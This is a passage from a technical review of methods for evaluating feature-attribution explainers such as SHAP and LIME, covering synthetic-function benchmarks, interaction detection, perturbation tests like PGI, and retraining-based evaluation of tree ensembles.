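Carmichael and Scheirer use models that are sums of terms, each of which may depend on several features. Their reference explanation is the value of each term at the input being explained. To compare these values with an explainer's single score per feature, they developed an algorithm called MatchEffects. It links each term to the scores of the features in it, groups all terms and scores that are linked directly or indirectly, and compares the sum of the terms in each group with the sum of the scores. For x1 + x2·x3, it compares the score of x1 with the value of x1, and the sum of the scores of x2 and x3 with the value of x2·x3.

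They also match the baselines. SHAP measures each term's contribution relative to that term's average, so they add the average back to the SHAP score. For LIME, they undo the rescaling of the features and multiply each coefficient by the feature's value.

Grouping removes the need for a sharing rule, but the test then cannot check how an explainer divides an interaction among its features. The two features of AND form a single group, so any two scores with the right total pass, including scores that give everything to x1. Overlapping terms make the groups larger, so all four features of x1·x2 + x2·x3 + x3·x4 fall into one group. The same would usually happen with a tree ensemble, since even Yang and colleagues' depth-2 model contained nearly every possible pair. For such a model, the test would check only that the scores add up to the prediction.

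Carmichael and Scheirer saw this danger and report a second number, which measures how much the features in the model's terms overlap with those in the explainer's. It is 1 if every term has its own score, 0.5 for AND, and 1/k for a single term with k features. A low value indicates that the comparison is not very informative, but it cannot supply the missing information. None of the models they explained was a tree.

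In the main experiment of *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 random expressions, with independent features between −1 and 1, and ran five explainers directly on the expressions. SHAP had the smallest errors, but the errors of all five grew with the number of features, the number of interactions, and the number of features in each interaction. Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that every explainer eventually fails, especially when features interact.

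SHAP's growing error must come from the way it was run, for example from too few samples for the number of features, because exact interventional Shapley values would have no error in this test, however strong the interactions. Linearity keeps the terms of one group from affecting the scores in another, and efficiency makes the scores within a group add up to the group's output minus its average, which the evaluators add back. Partial dependence, however, leaves interactions out, so its error has to grow with them.

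The comparison between explainers is also uneven, because they did not all explain the same functions. SHAP produced explanations for 91 per cent of them and LIME for only 39 per cent. LIME appeared to improve as the number of features rose, which Carmichael and Scheirer attribute to it having succeeded only on the simpler functions.

Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive spline models and additive neural networks on real data. They took the reference from the trained terms, so there was no gap between the model being explained and the function that supplied the reference. On housing, criminal justice and credit data, SHAP's average cosine distance from the reference was at most 0.003, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means no relation. LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. The researchers caution that their test can show that an explainer is poor, but not that it is faithful on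 all models.

### Eight functions tested at both levels

Oh's study does include trees. It uses eight features, independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1 except in the last scenario, and these functions:

| Scenario | Function |
|---|---|
| Additive | x1 + 2·x2 + x3 − x4 |
| Pair | x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4 |
| Suppressor | 2·x1 − 5·x1·x2 + x3 |
| Two pairs | 3·x1·x2 − 3·x3·x4 + x5 |
| XOR | XOR of x1 and x2, plus 0.5·x3 |
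| Three-way | 10·x1·x2·x3 |
| Conditional | 4·x1·x2 if x5 > 0.5, otherwise x1 |
| Correlated | as Pair, but with x1 and x3 strongly correlated |

The explainers had to find the interacting pairs for each input. To measure the interaction between features i and j, Oh's method, localized CBFI, evaluates the model four times: on the original input, with i replaced by a background value, with j replaced, and with both replaced. The interaction is the output for the original input, minus the two outputs with one feature replaced, plus the output with both replaced. Oh compared this method with k-SII, a Shapley interaction index that also needs only the model's outputs, and with exact TreeSHAP interaction values. The random forests and XGBoost models were trained on 3,000 slightly noisy rows.

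In the next table, precision is the share of an explanation's top k pairs that really interact, where k is the total number of interacting pairs. The last column gives the largest interaction reported for the additive function, in standard deviations of the output.

| Explained model | Method | Precision | Largest false interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function | localized CBFI | 0.998 | 0 |
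| The function | k-SII | 1.000 | 0 |
| Random forest | localized CBFI | 0.891 | 0.069 |
| Random forest | TreeSHAP | 0.906 | 0.047 |
| Random forest | k-SII | 0.944 | 0.042 |
| XGBoost | localized CBFI | 0.911 | 0.053 |
| XGBoost | TreeSHAP | 0.912 | 0.040 |
| XGBoost | k-SII | 0.943 | 0.038 |

The false interactions come from the trained models, not from errors in the explainers. Both kinds of ensemble had learned small interactions that the formula does not contain, as the three-leaf tree did. For an additive model, Oh's four outputs cancel exactly for every background row, so a nonzero result proves that the trained model is not additive.

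The joint term of a product nearly vanishes when either feature is close to its mean. At such an input, a spurious pair may be stronger in the forest than the true one. An explanation that ranked the spurious pair first would describe the forest correctly but lower the precision score. TreeSHAP does not use sampling, so sampling error cannot explain its precision of 0.906, although interaction values of this kind are usually path-dependent, which may also distort them. k-SII scored higher because it came closer to the formula, but it may or may not have described the forest better. When Oh averaged the interactions over many inputs, all three methods ranked the true pairs first in every scenario.

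Oh also shows that a correct interaction value can leave out important information. If x1 and x2 are independent and balanced, x1 has the same single-feature effect, joint term and Shapley value in OR at (1, 1) as in AND at (1, 0). But in OR, x1 = 1 is enough to guarantee the output, while in AND it is irrelevant because x2 = 0 already makes the output 0. Oh calls such a feature redundant in the OR case and gated in the AND case, and distinguishes the two by measuring the effect of the remaining features without it. In OR, x2 = 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and in AND, x2 = 0 lowers it from 0.25 to 0.

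On trained models, this rule identified 76 per cent of gated cases and 74 per cent of redundant ones. A rule based only on the feature's own effect and its interaction with x2 identified no gated or redundant cases. Applying Oh's rule to k-SII values worked about as well as localized CBFI, so a full set of Shapley quantities contains the information needed to identify these cases. This information is missing from the single score of x1, and a benchmark that scores one number per feature could not measure whether an explainer had found it.

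The same study gives a rough idea of how much a forest differs from its formula. Oh assigned each feature a label, such as amplified, gated or inactive, once from the function and once from the forest. The labels agreed in 95 per cent of cases when effects below 10 per cent of the output's standard deviation counted as zero, but in only 70 per cent when the cut-off was 1 per cent. The forests had reproduced the large effects well, so a reference taken from the formula is much safer for those than for the small ones.

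### Setting the share of interaction

Calling 5·x3·x4 an interaction overstates how much of it is joint. With features spread evenly between 0 and 1, six-sevenths of the variance of x3·x4 comes from effects of x3 alone and x4 alone. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, control the share exactly by using normally distributed features with a mean of zero. If x1 and x2 are independent, the average of x1·x2 for a given x1 is x1 times 0, so neither feature has any effect of its own. Their function is

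f = κ·[√(1 − τ)·A + √τ·H], with H = x1·x2 + x3·x4 + 0.8·x5·x6

A is a sum of single-feature curves. A and H are each scaled to a variance of 1, and κ sets the overall spread. When the features are independent, τ is the interactions' share of the variance. Selbæk and Hammer varied τ from 0 to 0.75. In other designs, they held τ at 0.2 and raised the correlation between features to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.85.

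They then trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on the data, and explained the trained models. To evaluate SHAP, they sorted the rows into 20 bins by the value of a feature, averaged the feature's SHAP values in each bin, and joined the averages into a curve. They summed the curves over all features to get predictions for new rows, and scored SHAP by how well these predictions fit the trained model's output (R²). The formula sets the conditions of the experiment, but the explanations are compared with the trained model, so a good explanation is not penalized when the model is badly trained.

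With independent features, SHAP scored 0.005 below partial dependence on average and scored lower in all five designs. Selbæk and Hammer had proved that no sum of single-feature curves can outperform partial dependence under independence, so SHAP could have scored higher only by chance. The small gap also follows from averaging the scores for each feature value. In AND with balanced features, the Shapley values of x1 = 1 (0.375 when x2 = 1 and 0.125 when x2 = 0) average 0.25, as do its permutation scores (0.5 and 0), and 0.25 is also the partial dependence score. So with independent features, the test cannot distinguish one rule for dividing interactions from another, however large τ is.

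Correlated features can also hide differences, because when two features are almost always equal, moving credit from one feature's curve to the other's hardly changes the sum. This may be why path-dependent and interventional TreeSHAP differed by only 0.0004 in R² on real datasets, even though Liu and colleagues found that the two value functions often give very different effects for individual features.

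The output scale is also a problem. The five independent designs are classification tasks, in which τ describes the log odds, but Selbæk and Hammer explained probabilities. On that scale the function has interactions even at τ = 0. They chose probabilities because a forest often outputs a probability of exactly 0 or 1, for which the log odds are infinite. Capping the probabilities did not solve this. On one dataset where 60 per cent of predictions were at the limits, the estimated additive share of the model's variance was −2.11.

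At a correlation of 0.85, the sum of the partial dependence curves still fitted the tree models better than the others, with an R² of 0.885 for boosted trees and 0.905 for random forests, against 0.541 for neural networks and 0.623 for support vector machines. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, without having tested it, that a tree's output stays within the range of its leaf values even for unrealistic combinations of features, while smooth models can extrapolate to extreme values. If they are right, the main objection to interventional Shapley values, that they rely on such combinations, is weaker for trees than for neural networks.

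### Trees trained on real data

Running an explainer on a known function is a good way to find faults in the explainer, provided its baseline and sharing rule match those of the reference explanation. It can also reveal software errors. Selbæk and Hammer discovered that the standard LIME program, when used for regression, stores its coefficients twice, once with the signs reversed, and that the obvious way of reading them returns the reversed copy. They now check the sign on a function known to increase in one feature.

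Rankings of explainers are less likely to carry over to real data. On 13 real datasets, where features are correlated, SHAP beat partial dependence by 0.096 and won on 12 of them, whereas partial dependence had won with independent features. Correlation also makes the model differ more from the formula. When Oh made x2 a near-copy of x1, XGBoost relied mainly on one of the two, and x2 was inactive in 72 per cent of its predictions. A reference that credited both features would be wrong for that model, and with real data nobody has a formula that would show which feature the model mainly used.

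A more informative experiment would train trees on data from a known function and compare three sets of scores for each prediction: those computed from the function, the tree's exact interventional Shapley values, and those the explainer produces. In the three-leaf example, this comparison would show that the errors of 0.11 and 0.24 come entirely from the tree and not from the explainer. Oh's study comes closest to this design, but it compares interacting pairs instead of feature scores, and it evaluates explanations of the forest against the formula. Varying tree depth and the correlation between features could show when a formula is an acceptable substitute for a reference taken from the tree.

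## Tests that need no reference explanation

For a tree trained on real data, evaluators have no generating formula and no agreed reference explanation. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, say this is why researchers judge explanations of tree models by substitutes such as stability and faithfulness. The usual substitute is a perturbation test, which works for a forest of any size because it only requires running the model on altered inputs.

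### Deletion, preservation and the prediction gap

Rahnama describes two common versions. Both replace K features of the input x with a baseline, such as their averages, to get an altered input x', and then compute

|f(x') − f(x)| / |x − x'|

Importance by deletion replaces the K features that the explanation ranks highest, so a good explanation should produce a large value. Importance by preservation replaces the K features ranked lowest, so a good explanation should produce a small one. The evaluator chooses K and the baseline.

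In a linear regression, replacing feature j with its average changes the output by |w_j|·|x_j − E[x_j]|. Dividing by the distance, |x_j − E[x_j]|, leaves |w_j|. With K = 1, explanations therefore score well on the deletion test if they rank features by the absolute values of the model's weights, which are the same for every input. Rahnama himself rejects those weights as a reference for single predictions.

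The prediction gap omits the division and adds random noise instead of using a fixed baseline:

PG(x, S) = E[ |f(x') − f(x)| ]

Here x' is x with independent noise added to every feature in the set S, and E is the average over the noise. OpenXAI, a public benchmark for explanations, calculates the gap for the top-ranked feature, then for the top two, and so on up to all the features, and averages the results to get PGI. PGI depends only on the order of the features and ignores the signs of their scores.

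### Joint effects

In trees A and B at (0, 0), changing either x1 or x2 alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, but changing both raises it to 1. A deletion test that changes one feature at a time would give both features zero importance, although together they determine the output.

Changing features cumulatively, as PGI does, avoids part of this problem. Suppose a tree has a third binary feature and computes x1·x2 + 0.1·x3. We explain the input (0, 0, 0) and delete a feature by changing it to 1. Deleting x1, x2 and x3 one at a time changes the output by 0, 0 and 0.1, so x3 looks like the only important feature. The cumulative test gives a different answer because deleting x1 and x2 together changes the output by 1.

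| Ranking | Top feature changed | Top two changed | All changed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.70 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.43 |

With (1, 1, 1) as the baseline, the exact Shapley values are (−0.5, −0.5, −0.1), which agree with the first ranking. Permutation importance with the same baseline gives the second ranking. Each method therefore does better on one of the two tests, with the same model, input and altered values in both. The result of the preservation test also depends on K. Changing only the lowest-ranked feature moves the output by 0.1 under the first ranking and by 0 under the second, but changing the lowest two moves it by 0.1 under the first and by 1 under the second.

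### Computing the gap exactly

Benchmarks usually estimate the prediction gap by drawing the noise many times and averaging, which introduces sampling error. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, show how to avoid this for tree ensembles by squaring the difference instead of taking its absolute value:

PG²(x, S) = E[ (f(x') − f(x))² ]

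The output is a sum of leaf values, one from each tree, so the square expands into a sum over pairs of leaves. If leaf u has the value y_u and the original prediction is c, then

PG²(x, S) = Σ_u Σ_v y_u·y_v·P(u, v) − 2c·Σ_u y_u·P(u) + c²

P(u) is the probability that the altered input reaches leaf u, and P(u, v) is the probability that it reaches both u and v. P(u, v) is 0 if u and v are different leaves of the same tree.

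These probabilities are easy to calculate because each leaf covers an interval of values for each feature. The altered input reaches both u and v only if every feature falls in the overlap of their two intervals. The noise is independent across features, so P(u, v) is a product with one factor per feature. For a feature in S, the factor is the probability that its noisy value lies in the overlap. For any other feature, the factor is 1 if the original value lies in the overlap and 0 if not. Moving from a node to its child changes only one factor, so the calculation takes time proportional to n² for an ensemble with n nodes.

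In tree A with independent, balanced features, for example, the usual rescaling to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 turns the values 0 and 1 into −1 and 1 and puts both thresholds at 0. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 keeps a feature on its side of the threshold with probability 0.841. Only one leaf has a nonzero value, and for the original input (1, 1) the formula reduces to 1 minus the probability of staying in that leaf. Perturbing both features gives 1 − 0.841² = 0.292.

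Gajewski and colleagues compared the exact results with sampling on XGBoost models of wine quality, California house prices and the severity of Parkinson's disease. With the same running time, ordinary sampling was off by an average of 6 to 16 per cent for single trees, but only 0.8 to 1.9 per cent for ensembles of up to 40 trees. A more evenly spread sample reduced the error for ensembles to between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent. The exact method loses its advantage as models grow, because its running time rises with the square of the model's size, while the time needed for a single sample rises at most in proportion to the model's size. For the hundreds of trees in a typical boosted model, sampling is probably accurate enough.

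Squaring also changes what the test measures. If one feature always changes the output by 0.3 and another changes it by 1, but only 10% of the time, the first has a larger average change (0.3 against 0.1) but a smaller average squared change (0.09 against 0.1).

### The choice of noise

Even an exact calculation depends on the noise the evaluator chooses. The next table gives the exact gap for tree A at two noise levels from the experiments. The absolute and squared versions are equal because the output changes by either 0 or 1.

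| Original input | Standard deviation of noise | x1 perturbed | Both perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.159 | 0.292 |
| (1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 |
| (0, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| (0, 0) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.0000002 |

A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so a test with small noise measures little more than how close the input is to the nearest thresholds. At (0, 0), the output changes only if both features cross at once, so the gap is much smaller than at (1, 1), even though switching both features changes the output by 1 in each case.

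Gajewski and colleagues also used PG² to rank features. Their greedy method picks the feature with the largest squared gap, then the feature that increases the gap most when added to the first, and so on. They compared this ranking with one based on the absolute scores from path-dependent TreeSHAP. In the ensembles, the two rankings had the same top feature for 13 to 57 per cent of inputs, depending on the dataset and the noise. Agreement rose with the noise, perhaps because larger noise moves feature values across more thresholds, which is closer to SHAP's averaging over the training data.

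The table shows the average of the squared gaps (PGI²) for the wine ensemble, where higher is better.

| Ranking | Test noise 0.1 | Test noise 0.3 | Test noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.221 |
| Greedy, noise 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.192 |
| Greedy, noise 0.3 | 0.022 | 0.078 | 0.266 |
| Greedy, noise 1.0 | 0.018 | 0.067 | 0.302 |

In every column, the best ranking is the one constructed with the same noise as the test. SHAP beat a greedy ranking in only a few cases across the three datasets, all of them cases where the construction and test noise levels differed by a factor of ten. Gajewski and colleagues say that the greedy method's success on this test is not very surprising. That success isn't guaranteed, since a greedy search can miss joint effects. In the three-feature example, it would pick x3 first and produce the worse of the two rankings.

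### Unrealistic inputs

Perturbation tests often run the model on inputs that could not occur. The bank in the earlier example has one column for domestic applicants, who make up 80 per cent of the total, and another for foreign ones. If a foreign applicant's value in the foreign column is replaced with the column's average, 0.2, a tree that splits at 0.5 treats the applicant as neither domestic nor foreign. For a domestic applicant, replacing the value in the domestic column with its average, 0.8, leaves it on the same side of the split. The output cannot change, so the column would appear unimportant even if the whole prediction depended on it.

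This is another case of the blame problem, and Rahnama compares it to adversarial examples, inputs for which a model makes a wrong prediction with high confidence. For a single tree, the evaluator can at least check which split sent the altered input to a different leaf. Gajewski and colleagues avoided the problem with categories by removing categorical columns, but independent noise can still produce unrealistic combinations of numerical values.

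The sufficiency measure of Dasgupta and colleagues avoids unrealistic inputs altogether, because it compares only real ones.

### Retraining after removal

Retraining is the most common remedy for unrealistic inputs. The evaluator removes the top-ranked features, trains a new model on the rest, and measures how much the error rises. The new model is never tested on inputs unlike its training data.

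Retraining takes a lot of computation because different inputs have different top features. Gajewski and colleagues trained one XGBoost model for every possible set of removed features. Removing up to three of the 17 features in the Parkinson's data requires 17 + 136 + 680 = 833 models. Removing ten out of 100 could require about 17 trillion.

A version that needs less computation replaces the top features separately in each row and trains a single new model on the altered data. Rahnama objects that the result depends on the replacement values and on new correlations among the replaced features. The pattern of replacements can also reveal the label. If correct explanations rank x1 first for approved applicants and x2 first for rejected ones, the new model can predict approval from which feature was replaced. Its error then stays low, so the correct explanations score badly.

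Even with unlimited computing power, retraining would test a different model. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal and the explained model is f = x1. If we remove x1 and retrain, the new model can use x2 instead without losing accuracy. x1 would then appear unimportant, although the explained model uses only x1.

In experiments on real data, Gajewski and colleagues removed the top one, two or three features from the inputs of each of the three ensembles, for nine comparisons in total. When they kept the original model and replaced the features with random values, removing the features ranked highest by the greedy method with noise of 0.1 raised the error more than removing SHAP's top features in eight comparisons. When they retrained the model, removing SHAP's top features raised the error more in all nine. They consider the differences under random replacement significant only for house prices,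 where which ranking does better clearly depends on whether the evaluator retrains the model.

### Results for tree ensembles

*Faithfulness of Local Explanations for Tree-Based Ensemble Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Geurts and Boström, 2025) examines explanations of tree ensembles. Rahnama's 2025 thesis concludes from perturbation tests that KernelSHAP and local permutation importance are faithful for gradient boosting and random forests.

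This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the thesis's other conclusion, that local explanations are unfaithful for logistic regression and naive Bayes. It would be strange if the methods worked on hundreds of interacting trees but failed on a sum of separate terms. More likely, the conclusions differ because they come from different kinds of test. The thesis compared explanations of the simple models with the models' own terms, and mismatched baselines and categorical columns can distort that comparison. Perturbation tests avoid that mismatch, but they resemble the methods they evaluate. Permutation importance is almost the same calculation as a one-feature deletion test, so the finding for trees is weaker evidence for it than for KernelSHAP, which also replaces features but combines the results differently.

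*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this overlap in a larger comparison. They trained logistic regressions, random forests and XGBoost models on 32 datasets and explained the predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and scores it by the change in output. One of their tests, Faithfulness Estimate, perturbs features and measures the correlation between their scores and the changes in the prediction. They grouped the results by the models' accuracy and by whether all three models were right or all three wrong.

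| Method | Faithfulness Estimate, range of group averages | Average sensitivity, range of group averages |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.89 to 1.46 |
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.12 to 0.45 |

Pereira and colleagues recognise that feature ablation probably scores so well because it works much like the test. If both used the same replacement values and changed one feature at a time, the correlation would be exactly 1 on any model. Exact Shapley values have no such advantage. In the three-feature example, their sizes (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) have the worst possible correlation, −1, with the changes in output (0, 0, 0.1).

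They recommend Selectivity, which removes features cumulatively, as a fairer comparison. But the three methods scored almost the same on it, with averages no more than about 0.04 apart within any group. Without a random ranking's score, we can't tell whether all three did well or the test was insensitive. The averages also combine logistic regressions with tree ensembles, so they don't show how well any method explained trees.

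The last column of the table measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so lower values mean more stable explanations. LIME was usually much more stable than KernelSHAP, but KernelSHAP used only 200 samples per explanation on datasets with 93 features on average, so much of its instability may be sampling error. Stability is a doubtful goal for trees. In tree A with x1 = 1, moving x2 across its threshold changes the exact Shapley values from (0.125, −0.375) to (0.375, 0.375), however small the move. An explanation that stayed the same would be wrong on at least one side of the threshold. Ayad and colleagues found that the most stable of their six methods, a local surrogate model similar to LIME, also gave too much importance to irrelevant features.

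### The reference implied by the test

A perturbation test still requires a choice of reference. Faithfulness Estimate compares each explanation with a list of numbers, one per feature, which serves as a reference explanation. When the test replaces one feature at a time, these numbers are the feature-ablation scores, so each feature gets the full value of every interaction it takes part in. Cumulative deletion and PGI do not specify a score for each feature, but they still define the best ranking as the one that changes the output most under the chosen replacements. The evaluator makes the same decisions about baseline and interactions as someone choosing a value function for Shapley values, but usually doesn't state them.

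This helps explain why studies that share a benchmark can still disagree about which method is the most faithful, as Sarpong and Commey report. It also helps explain why the best explainer for LambdaMART depended on the measure in the tests by Rahnama and colleagues.

A perturbation test is most informative when its changes match the way people will use the explanation. If a lender uses attributions to tell rejected applicants which single change would help most, a suitable test changes one feature at a time by a realistic amount. At (0, 0), this test would correctly show that no single change to x1 or x2 helps. It would be the wrong test for an auditor who wants to know which features the decision depends on, because it would not show that x1 and x2 determine the decision together.
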